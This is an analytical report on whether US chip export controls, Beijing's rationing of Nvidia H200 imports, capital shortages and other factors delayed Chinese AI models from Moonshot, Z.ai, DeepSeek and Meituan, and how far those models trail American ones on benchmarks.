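In 2026, Beijing's limit determined how many of these chips could enter China. Washington could have approved twice as many without any more arriving. If Beijing had admitted every chip that Washington approved, Chinese companies could have had almost 700,000 more than the July limit allowed.

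Washington's limit would have come next, since it approved only about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that sellers asked to ship. That request total probably overstates what developers wanted, because several distributors can apply to supply the same customer and buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need. Trivium's report implies that the leading companies asked Beijing for more than 400,000. The approved totals for individual companies are also uncertain. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, which is twice the reported ceiling per customer.

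H200 prices suggest that the government was holding back imports and that developers would have bought more. At the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. This comes from a single unnamed person, and a worldwide memory shortage had probably made servers more expensive everywhere. Still, the price tripled while 600,000 H200s were just across the border.

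The H200 case is also weak evidence about the chips that Washington still bans. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips were on offer in China for more than 20 million yuan. Beijing might have rationed Blackwells too if they had been legal, but the ban has left that untested.

Adding 600,000 H100-equivalents to the 2.8 million that Chinese companies had at the end of 2025 would have increased their compute by about a fifth. With effective compute growing 12- to 50-fold a year, the rationing delayed Chinese developers by between two and a half and four weeks, if all of them would have shared equally in the increase.

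A single developer could gain more. With 10,000 H200s at 40% utilisation, a company could pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3 in about ten weeks. With 75,000, the most that Washington reportedly allowed each customer, it could finish in nine or ten days if the larger cluster ran as efficiently. That would save about two months if the company's method and data were ready, but very little otherwise.

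Compared with a world that never had export controls, some of the delay from Beijing's rationing is due to the controls. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that two rounds of American restrictions, on Huawei and chipmaking machines under the first Trump administration and on AI chips from 2022, pushed Beijing to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority. Without them, Beijing might well have let companies keep buying from Nvidia. This history is not relevant to an official's decision on one more H200 licence in 2026, because the licence would have had no effect either way.

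China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the controls, though. It founded its leading foundry, SMIC, in 2000, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading every major part of the industry by 2030. The interests of the chipmakers and the developers would probably have conflicted to some extent even without the controls.

### Why Beijing held the chips back

Beijing's main reason seems to be that cheap, legal H200s would take customers from Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before the controls, and Chinese makers had reached 41% by 2025, according to figures Chan cites. Chinese makers improve their chips and software partly by serving demanding customers, many of whom they would lose if Nvidia resumed large-scale sales.

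Chinese officials also worried about security. Under Trump's arrangement, the US government collects 25% of the proceeds as a tariff, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. According to TrendForce, Beijing feared that someone could tamper with them during this detour. Two new regulations on supply-chain security had also prompted a wider search for foreign dependencies.

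For the longer term, the Chinese government is drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on a national network of AI data centres. Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, reports that 80% of the technology would have to be Chinese. That requirement would keep limiting the use of foreign chips, whatever Washington licensed. The plan also depends on Huawei and its rivals making far more chips than they can now.

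The training-only condition on the H200s is revealing. Domestic chips are weakest at training, so Beijing let in foreign chips where they were hardest to replace and kept the inference market for Chinese makers. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, said that it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". FDD (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, sees the limited imports as a way of buying time for the move to domestic chips. If Chinese officials had thought that developers had enough chips for training, they would have had little reason to make this exception. (They may have had a diplomatic one. Trivium points out that the limited imports let Trump claim a success at little cost to Beijing.)

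Beijing accepted a shortage it could have relieved within weeks, evidently because it thought protecting its chipmakers was worth some delay to its developers. The condition is hard to enforce, because a company that trains on new H200s can move its older Nvidia chips to inference.

### Is money the real shortage?

American companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones, but how much more depends on what one counts. Lee, in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, collects figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, and from the investment firm Capital Group:

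| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Capital spending by big technology companies, 2025 | $425 billion | $57 billion | 7.5 |
| The same, 2026 (estimate) | $791 billion | $118 billion | 6.7 |

The first row is the least useful here, although it is the most quoted, because it leaves out the profits that companies like Alibaba put into their own data centres and the money invested by the state, which does more of the investing in China. Capital spending is a closer measure of spending on chips, although some of it goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

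The gap is much wider for start-ups. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion, while all Chinese AI start-ups together raised $16.2 billion. Anthropic's tenfold lead over MiniMax and Z.ai in compute spending is consistent with that gap.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made the best-known statement on the other side when he told the Chinese business outlet Waves in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He was not looking for investors at the time, so he had no obvious reason to play down a lack of money. But DeepSeek was unusual in belonging to a successful hedge fund, which Liang also ran. Frontier training was also much cheaper in 2024 than it is now, and by July 2026 Liang was asking investors for money to buy compute. His remark is good evidence about DeepSeek in 2024 but weak evidence about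 MiniMax or Z.ai in any year.

A developer's budget and the supply of chips both limit how much compute it can buy:

compute bought = the smaller of (budget ÷ price, chips available)

Export controls limit how many chips Chinese companies can buy and also make those chips more expensive. So even a start-up that is short of money would get more compute if the controls ended.

The chip shortage can also cause low spending. A company that cannot get chips does not build data centres for them, and investors have less reason to fund a developer that will struggle to spend the money. The large Chinese companies have shown that they will spend when they can. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. That is about 30% of Capital Group's estimate of 2026 capital spending by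 all big Chinese technology companies.

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would cost roughly $18 billion to $24 billion, which these companies could also have afforded. The 3.4 million chips that sellers asked to ship would have cost $100 billion or more, nearly as much as the companies' total capital spending for the year. So if both governments had allowed the sales, money would have limited purchases before the companies had bought all 3.4 million.

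Lee gives reasons Chinese companies would spend less even with free access to chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can rent out new data centres to customers worldwide, while China's largest cloud companies earn 90 to 95% of their revenue at home, where developers are in a price war and few people pay for chatbots. Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% in the second quarter of 2026 while its net profit fell 75%, but it was then still able to raise money for more AI by selling investors about $10.2 billion of new shares. None of these financial pressures comes directly from export controls.

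This affects how much compute the controls withhold. The estimate of 30 to 50% by the end of 2025 assumes that Chinese companies would have kept their old share of American AI chips, a fifth to a quarter. But American companies have greatly raised their spending since then, and Chinese companies might not have kept up. If Chinese companies had bought only 12% of the chips, which was their share of the two countries' big-technology capital spending in 2025, they would have had about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, fewer than the 2.8 million they actually had from all sources.

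On that assumption, the controls did not reduce total compute, though they forced companies to use H20s and Huawei chips instead of the H100s they preferred. But the 12% comes from a year when the controls were already holding spending down, so it understates the share under free trade. The true share is probably between 12% and 25%, which would make the loss correspondingly smaller than the original estimate.

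A shortage of money therefore explains part of the compute gap, especially for the start-ups. Chan says that export controls and limited capital both constrain their compute, and the evidence does not show how much each contributes. In 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were limited more by restrictions on importing chips than by a lack of money to buy them.

### Does China want the most capable model?

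Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, scientific research and public services, not build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The government's "AI Plus" programme is meant to spread AI in this way, and robotics is a major priority in the latest Five-Year Plan. Chinese developers also give many of their models away, which wins users even when the models aren't the best. Airbnb's customer-service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

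Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the related argument that countries now compete over how quickly they adopt AI as well as over who builds the best model, and that smaller models trained on older chips can be very valuable. This argument is a reason to care less about the frontier, but it does not show that chips have no effect on when Chinese developers reach it. The article accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' compute.

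Chan attributes China's focus on adoption partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a lack of compute and capital. If Beijing mainly wants adoption, extra chips might go to inference, and training would not happen any sooner. But a country that cannot build the largest clusters has good reason to focus on adoption instead. Chan also says that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, which suggests that some people in China wanted to go faster.

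Beijing's preference for adoption at least predates the chip shortage. China's 2017 national AI plan, published five years before the chip controls, already aimed to bring AI into industry and government. It also set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so it does not suggest that Beijing was content to come second.

Companies also have their own aims. Chan notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. The large-scale distillation that Anthropic attributes to both companies fits that aim, since a company that only wanted cheap software for factories could have skipped much of that work.

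Beijing shows some signs of moving in the same direction. In July it gave up some protection for its chipmakers so that developers could train better models, and the planned data-centre network would add a lot of compute. But the H200 limit was small. According to The Straits Times, Beijing was considering fewer than 200,000 of these older chips for the whole country, while a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A government set on having the best model soon would probably have let in all the chips in Hong Kong. It looks as if Beijing wants its developers to stay close to the frontier but will not sacrifice its chip industry to put them in front.

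### How a deliberate follower would behave

A developer may also choose to follow for commercial reasons. The leader pays for many experiments that fail. A follower waits to see what works, copies it and sells the result for less. Its release date is roughly:

follower's release = leader's release + time to copy

Suppose an American company releases a model on 1 January. A follower spends a month studying it, two months collecting its outputs and preparing data, three months training and a month testing, then releases its own model on 1 August. If the American company had released its model two months later, the follower would have too, however many chips it had.

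If a developer has its method and data ready but is waiting for chips to complete its cluster in May, it starts training in May whether the American model comes out in January or March.

Extra chips still help the follower a little. With twice as many, it finishes its training run in six weeks and releases its model in mid-June. No number of chips would bring the release forward to January, because the follower has nothing to copy before then. To lead, it would have to do its own experiments, which take a great many chips.

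We can't tell from release dates whether Chinese developers are following by choice, because a developer that is short of chips has to copy too. We would expect the four-month gap between o1 and DeepSeek's R1 from a deliberate follower, from a developer without the chips to explore on its own, or from a rival that had been working on the same idea all along.

How developers use their resources is better evidence of whether they follow by choice. A company that chose to follow would not need to buy chips at twice the normal price or spend much on exploratory research. Chinese companies do buy chips at that price, and MiniMax and Z.ai spend heavily on experiments. Some of those experiments may be needed just to copy others' work, since a published method rarely works at the first attempt. On balance, though, it seems more likely that these companies follow because they have to than because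 they want to.

### Electricity and researchers

China has plenty of electricity. Chan reports that it added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. About 80% of this was solar and wind, which run well below capacity on average, but even at a fifth of capacity the new plants would supply over 100 gigawatts. The 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China would need less than 4 gigawatts, even if all were as inefficient as the Huawei chips at Horinger. A particular data centre may have to wait for a grid connection, but extra electricity would not have produced an earlier model. The exception is Hong Kong, where electricity matters mainly because Beijing wants the chips to stay there.

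Power shortages are more likely to hold back the United States than China. The International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024 and about 9% of the country's electricity. If waits for grid connections delay American training runs, China's capability lag could shrink even if no Chinese model arrives sooner.

China's supply of researchers is harder to judge. Chan cites a count in which Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. The count comes from a study of whether top Chinese researchers have stayed in the United States, so many of them presumably work for American companies. China clearly trains enough people to staff several frontier developers. It may have fewer people who have run very large training jobs, since engineers learn this mainly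 by working on large clusters. Any lack of experience would then be partly a result of the chip shortage, and would last for some time after the chips arrived.

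## What has delayed Chinese models in practice?

Chinese developers rarely announce release dates in advance, so most of what outsiders know about delays comes from employees and investors who talk to journalists without giving their names. For four developers there is enough evidence to compare at least some plans with results:

| Model | Reported plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | None known | Released July 2025 |
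| Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | None known | Released January 2026 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | None known | Released 17 July 2026 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K4 | Around January 2027, at the usual interval | Expected mid-2027 if Moonshot loses its overseas chips |
| DeepSeek's R2 | May 2025 | Not released; the next major model was V4 |
| DeepSeek's V4 | Mid-February 2026, then late April | Preview released 24 April 2026 |
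| Z.ai's GLM-5.5 | November 2026 | Unfinished in late November |
| Meituan's LongCat 2.0 | None known | Announced June 2026 |

### Moonshot

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, and it kept to that schedule under the export controls by using Nvidia chips outside China. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news report, cites The Information's finding that these chips were decisive for developing Kimi K3. In *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, Yu (2026) describes further allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware for K3 and distilled American models. K3's on-time release is therefore weak evidence of what Moonshot could do without such chips.

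Pre-training K3 did not require a huge number of chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 2,000 GB300s could do it in about four months.

In July, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that Moonshot planned to make K4 much larger than K3 and was looking for additional Blackwell chips. By early November, it was looking for Nvidia GPUs in Europe, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). Moonshot therefore wanted more compute than it had even before Washington announced its rule on overseas rentals on 16 November.

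On 26 November Reuters reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). In that case, K4 would come out around mid-2027, about six months late.

The forecast is plausible as a worst case. With effective compute growing 12- to 50-fold a year, a developer that loses roughly 70 to 85% of its compute falls six months behind, and Moonshot rents most of its chips abroad. But the rule still allows small rentals, and existing large ones can continue until February.

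Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week of the announcement, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. An index quoted by The Business Times put the price of renting a B300, one of the Blackwell chips, at $7.72 an hour at the end of October. At that price, $150 million would buy about 19 million chip-hours, a little over three times what K3's pre-training would take. That might have been enough for K4's final run, though not for the experiments before it.

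Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in its latest funding round, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. The Indonesian deal would have cost about 4% of that, so a lack of money doesn't explain the loss.

The alternatives are all much worse for a large training run. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes documents obtained by Bloomberg in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with banned B300s. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, that is 256 chips, which would take more than two and a half years to pre-train K3. They would be useful for experiments, or for serving some of the customers Moonshot turned away in July.

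Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Pre-training a model of K3's size in 90 days would take about 27,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, or a twelfth of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and K4 is supposed to be much larger than K3. Moonshot would have to outbid other customers for the chips and then adapt its software to them.

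Moonshot has problems besides chips. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had slowed its work. It has started distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic have made theirs harder to copy. The slowdown from these safeguards has already happened, whereas the longer interval between models is still a prediction.

Moonshot's behaviour supports its staff's account of the delays. A company with enough chips would not have agreed to spend $150 million on more, or started looking for them in Europe. The staff may have a reason to exaggerate the delays to Beijing, which decides how many H200s companies can import. They have little reason to exaggerate them to investors, because Moonshot is discussing another funding round before a possible stock-market listing.

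### Z.ai

Until the autumn of 2026, Z.ai released models more often than Moonshot. GLM-5 came out in February. Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), describes it as comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were then two to three months old. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 in April, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 around mid-August. It then released nothing for almost 100 days.

Z.ai's next flagship was supposed to be GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters. Two people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release it in November. One of them said that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay, and that Z.ai had then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year. The same person said the new rule on overseas chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Dozens of outlets have repeated this explanation for the delay, but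 it comes from a single unnamed person.

The first part of that explanation seems fairly reliable because it supports the accusation by American companies and agencies that Z.ai distills their models without permission. An insider who wanted sympathy would have blamed the chip controls rather than the safeguards.

The new rule can't have caused Z.ai to miss its November target. Washington announced the rule in the middle of that month, when Z.ai was still training a model it had meant to release within two weeks. A more general shortage of chips could have contributed. 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says insufficient computing power directly affects both training and daily operation. It also mentions a difficult investment market, but gives no evidence of how either problem affected GLM-5.5.

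It is less obvious why the rule should delay the model further, because Z.ai has its own large data centre. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report, Z.ai has completed a one-gigawatt site, using only Chinese chips, to develop its GLM models. Part of the site was running by July. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, adds that Z.ai runs several clusters of more than 10,000 chips, none of them from Nvidia.

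Five clusters of 10,000 Huawei 910Cs would use only about 80 megawatts, a small fraction of the one gigawatt cited for the Z.ai site. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, a gigawatt would power about 475,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what Huawei will make in 2026. The Z.ai site may have room for that many chips, but Z.ai still has to get them.

A single cluster also could not train GLM-5.5 quickly. Z.ai has not disclosed how much compute the model needs, but if it needs about as much as K3, which is almost the same size, pre-training would take roughly eight months on 10,000 950DTs. Z.ai could shorten this by joining several clusters, which is hard, or by renting Nvidia chips abroad.

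If the new rule does delay GLM-5.5, the most likely reason is that Z.ai was using rented chips for at least part of the work. The rule could also cause a delay indirectly, because Moonshot and others who lose their overseas chips will compete with Z.ai for Chinese ones.

Z.ai had good reason to advertise its independence from Nvidia. Its shares rose 37% on news of the data centre, according to *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026), which uses the company's Chinese name. Z.ai is also on the Entity List, the US government's export blacklist, so it can't expect licences for Nvidia's H200s. But the Reuters report four months later suggests that it still needed Nvidia's chips.

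On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4 as a stopgap. It modified an existing model with 750 billion parameters to run a block of its layers twice, which adds computation for each word without adding parameters. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, notes that Z.ai claims the model is comparable to ones with 2 to 3 trillion parameters but published no benchmark scores. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, gave the model his usual informal test, asking it to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and found the results similar in quality to GLM-5.3's.

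Z.ai's customers thus got a new model in November, as planned, but probably a weaker one than Z.ai had intended. More chips could have helped Z.ai finish GLM-5.5 sooner if the training run was slow, but would have helped less if Z.ai was waiting for data it could no longer collect from Claude or GPT. Even then, Z.ai could have used extra chips to generate training data with its own models, though that data would have been worse.

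### DeepSeek

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s. A chip shortage does not seem to have delayed R1 much. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in 2026 that research on chain-of-thought reasoning, the method behind R1, takes very few chips and mainly needs ideas. This is consistent with R1 coming out only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. However, DeepSeek still needed a strong base model to start from.

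DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips is the clearest case of a delay caused by hardware. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had planned to release R2 that May, and that Chinese officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's chips after R1's success.

Better hardware would probably have prevented the failure, but American controls were only partly responsible, since DeepSeek still had Nvidia chips to return to. Nobody outside the company can say how much the controls and the officials each contributed.

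R2 was also short of data. The *Financial Times* reported that labelling, in which people write or check examples for the model to learn from, had taken longer than DeepSeek expected. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* reports that labelling was still a bottleneck a year later, when Liang discussed it with investors (李 and 温, 2026). More chips would not have sped up the people doing this work.

Press reports in January 2026 predicted that DeepSeek would release its next major model, V4, in mid-February. Liang later told his staff to expect it in late April, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release* (2026), and DeepSeek released a preview on 24 April. That was about two months later than predicted, but the February date did not come from DeepSeek, so V4 may not have been delayed.

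DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, at the end of July. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that it had the same design and size as the preview and that all the improvement came from more post-training, the stage in which a developer refines a model after pre-training. With more chips, DeepSeek might have released this version sooner, because much of post-training is reinforcement learning, which requires a lot of inference.

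DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that DeepSeek used Ascends for part of the model's training. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has said which part. Liang reportedly counted DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips as equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwells. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider this fair for serving users and much of post-training, but estimate that the Huawei chips would be worth only 1,600 to 2,000 Blackwells for pre-training. They think DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

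### Liang's leaked remarks

Liang's comments come from a four-hour meeting with investors on 20 May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. According to the summary in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. He said it was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and trying to catch up with a twentieth of the compute. He also said that Huawei's software was no longer a problem, but Chinese factories could not make enough chips.

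The transcript is probably genuine, though not exact. 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, explains that speech-recognition software produced it and an AI system tidied it without separating the speakers. According to a note in the file, some names and numbers may be wrong. 姚 could not find the recording or any public confirmation from DeepSeek, but an institutional investor in DeepSeek told 李 and 温 that the transcript was authentic. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, also report that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round within days of the leak, which would be odd if the transcript were forged.

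Liang's numbers are consistent with each other. A developer with a twentieth of the leader's compute should be about nine to 14 months behind if effective compute grows 12- to 50-fold a year, and Liang put the gap at 12 to 18 months. The agreement is not strong evidence that chips caused the whole gap, since he may have had a similar calculation in mind when he spoke.

凤凰网财经's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) also reports Liang Wenfeng as saying that DeepSeek trains models of their current size because it lacks the compute for larger ones, which would certainly be better. If so, the shortage mainly made V4 weaker, because DeepSeek accepted a smaller model to keep its release date. With 20,000 more Nvidia chips, DeepSeek would probably have released a better V4 in April rather than the same V4 in February.

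The shortage also affected how many people could use V4. According to 凤凰网财经, DeepSeek first set the price high because it feared attracting too many customers, and later cut it to a quarter of that level.

Liang was raising money to buy compute, but his interests were mixed. He was contributing 40% of the 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in DeepSeek's first funding round himself, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), and investors had taken up the rest. Few founders would choose to tell new shareholders that their company is more than a year behind. He also expected the remarks to stay private, so he was not using them to lobby either government.

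His comment that Huawei's software is fine deserves more caution, because DeepSeek depends on Huawei for its allocation of chips and would be unwise to criticise it in front of dozens of investors. The software may still have improved since 2025, especially for running finished models. But if V4's pre-training had gone smoothly on Huawei's chips, Huawei would probably have announced it.

### Meituan

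Meituan is the main counterexample to the view that Chinese developers need Nvidia. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without ever rolling back to an earlier checkpoint. To check whether this was possible, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimated the compute required. The model uses only about 48 billion parameters per token, so they estimate that training it on 35 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ FLOP. That would take about 33 days on 50,000 Huawei 910Bs or similar chips.

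Meituan never said how long the run took, how efficiently it used the chips or how often they failed. It had some reason to present the run favourably, since Beijing wants companies to adopt Chinese chips. But the figures it gave are consistent with each other, and it also said that each chip had less memory than an H800, an unfavourable detail it had little reason to invent.

About 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would have finished the same run in 29 days. With unlimited access to Nvidia chips, Meituan would have needed a fifth as many chips and much less engineering, but would not necessarily have finished the final run much sooner. The extra engineering may have delayed the start by months, but nobody can tell because Meituan never published a plan.

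LongCat 2.0 is also some way from the frontier. In independent tests, it performs at about the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Training LongCat took less than half the compute estimated for K3 and about a fiftieth of that for Grok 4. Meituan's run shows that a rich company can train a good model on Chinese chips if it has 50,000 of them, but Moonshot has to rent its chips.

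### What other executives say

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, also blamed compute. He said that American developers had 10 to 100 times as much as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Liang's factor of 20 falls within that range. Lin said that OpenAI was putting enormous resources into the next generation of models, while in China "we are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand".

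Lin's complaint is about experiments more than final training runs, so any effect would appear one or two models later. Some of the shortage is Alibaba's own choice, because it could give up revenue by serving fewer customers and give those chips to its researchers. Lin ran a research team, so he may also have been arguing for a larger share of the company's chips.

Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said at the same event that the gap between China and the United States might be widening, a candid remark given that his company had just listed its shares in Hong Kong. His reason was that American companies have strong models they have not released, which bears on how to measure the gap but not on its cause.

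Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, was more optimistic. He thought a Chinese company could lead the world in AI in three to five years. He said this would require China to make better advanced chips, persuade more businesses to use AI, and put more resources into basic research. In his view, Chinese engineers are very good at getting a lot out of a few chips but lack "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm". Of these executives, Yao gave the most weight to causes other than chips.

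Executives have reasons both to overstate and to understate the chip shortage. In January 2026 Beijing was deciding whether to let companies import H200s, so anyone who wanted them had an incentive to say publicly that chips were scarce. It is also more comfortable to blame a lack of chips than a lack of ideas. But executives at a company selling shares want investors to believe that it can manage with the chips it has.

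Statements that go against the speaker's interests are helpful evidence. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, usually plays down the effects of American controls. But its article *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes a Chinese industry analyst, Xiang Ligang, who expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last for quite some time and points to the cost of building large training clusters. Xiang also says China can compete on cheap, practical AI instead, which is closer to the usual official message.

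Together, the statements are good evidence that leading developers are short of compute, but it is hard to tell from them how much that shortage has delayed any particular model. Only the Moonshot forecast gives a date that a developer would have met with more chips.

### Which delays were due to chips?

No released Chinese model has a documented delay clearly due to American chip controls alone. R2 comes closest. It was late largely because of unsuitable chips, but pressure from Chinese officials and slow data labelling also contributed. Moonshot's K2, K2.5 and K3 came out at regular intervals. For V4, there is better evidence that the controls led to a smaller model and a higher price at first than that they delayed its release.

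A delay to Moonshot's K4 could be the first caused mainly by the controls. Moonshot has the money and was looking for chips, and it has said which source of compute it is losing and how long the resulting delay would be. Whether the controls are the main cause will depend on how much overseas compute it loses.

Chip controls were not the main reason GLM-5.5 missed its November date. The only cause an insider has named is the loss of data from American models, and the rental rule came too late to have caused the delay. A shortage of chips may have played some part, because Z.ai was training a much larger model than before.

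It is hard to tell how much each cause contributed to the rest of the slowdown. 快科技 observes that Chinese developers released new models about every two months in the first half of 2026 and then went quiet from September. The rental rule came later, so it did not start the lull. Anthropic had been blocking distillers for months by the time it announced its results in October. Then, within four days in November, Washington announced the rental rule, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s, and the rule took effect. Experts interviewed by AFP for Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) agreed that the tighter restrictions were reducing access to chips in the short term.

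If GLM-5.5 comes out in March 2027, about four months late, the new rule will not have caused the part of the delay before mid-November. After that, Z.ai will have had fewer rented chips and less distilled data. A developer that loses one of these would normally use more of the other, so even Z.ai's engineers may not be able to tell how many weeks each restriction added to the delay.

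## Can the evidence separate a chip limit from other limits?

A single delay has too many causes to show whether chips were the limit, so many analysts compare Chinese and American models over time. They ask how far the Chinese models trail, and whether that gap changes after the US changes its chip rules.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one capabilities index, and on that index every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 in April. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured its lag on Epoch's index and on a rival index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Stanford's AI Index compares the top scores on a public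 leaderboard, and Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarises the result. The estimates run from about one month to eight, with an earlier maximum of 14:

| Measure | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, average since 2023 | The best at each date | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI's tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |
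| DeepSeek's own choice of tests, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | 2 months |
| Epoch's index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Stanford's AI Index, March 2026 | ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 | 2.7% of the score |

The two figures for DeepSeek V4 differ because they come from different tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included two that developers could not have trained on. On CAISI's tests, V4 matched Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science, but it solved only 46% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6, and scored 44% against 60% at rewriting programs in another language. Overall, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is part of the Commerce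 Department, which runs the export controls and might like to see a large gap, but committing to the tests in advance left CAISI little room to produce one.

The Artificial Analysis index has a similar problem. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of it. Developers everywhere train hard on these tasks, and anyone distilling another model can easily collect examples of them. Kimi K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where it scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

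Stanford's 2.7% is the least informative figure, although headlines about near-parity rely on it. The leaderboard rates models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and the zero point of its scale is arbitrary, so a percentage difference means little. Claude Opus 4.6 led by about 40 points. If the leaderboard uses the same scale as chess ratings, users would prefer its answers about 56% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 had trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4% in February 2025, so by this measure the gap had grown.

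Even a single index gives different lags depending on how one counts. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025. Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max both passed that score on 20 April 2026, a lag of a little over eight months. But K2.6 scored 151.6, and the first American model to pass that level was Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, only five months earlier. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because American scores rose in jumps, so a small change in the score used for comparison can change the lag by months.

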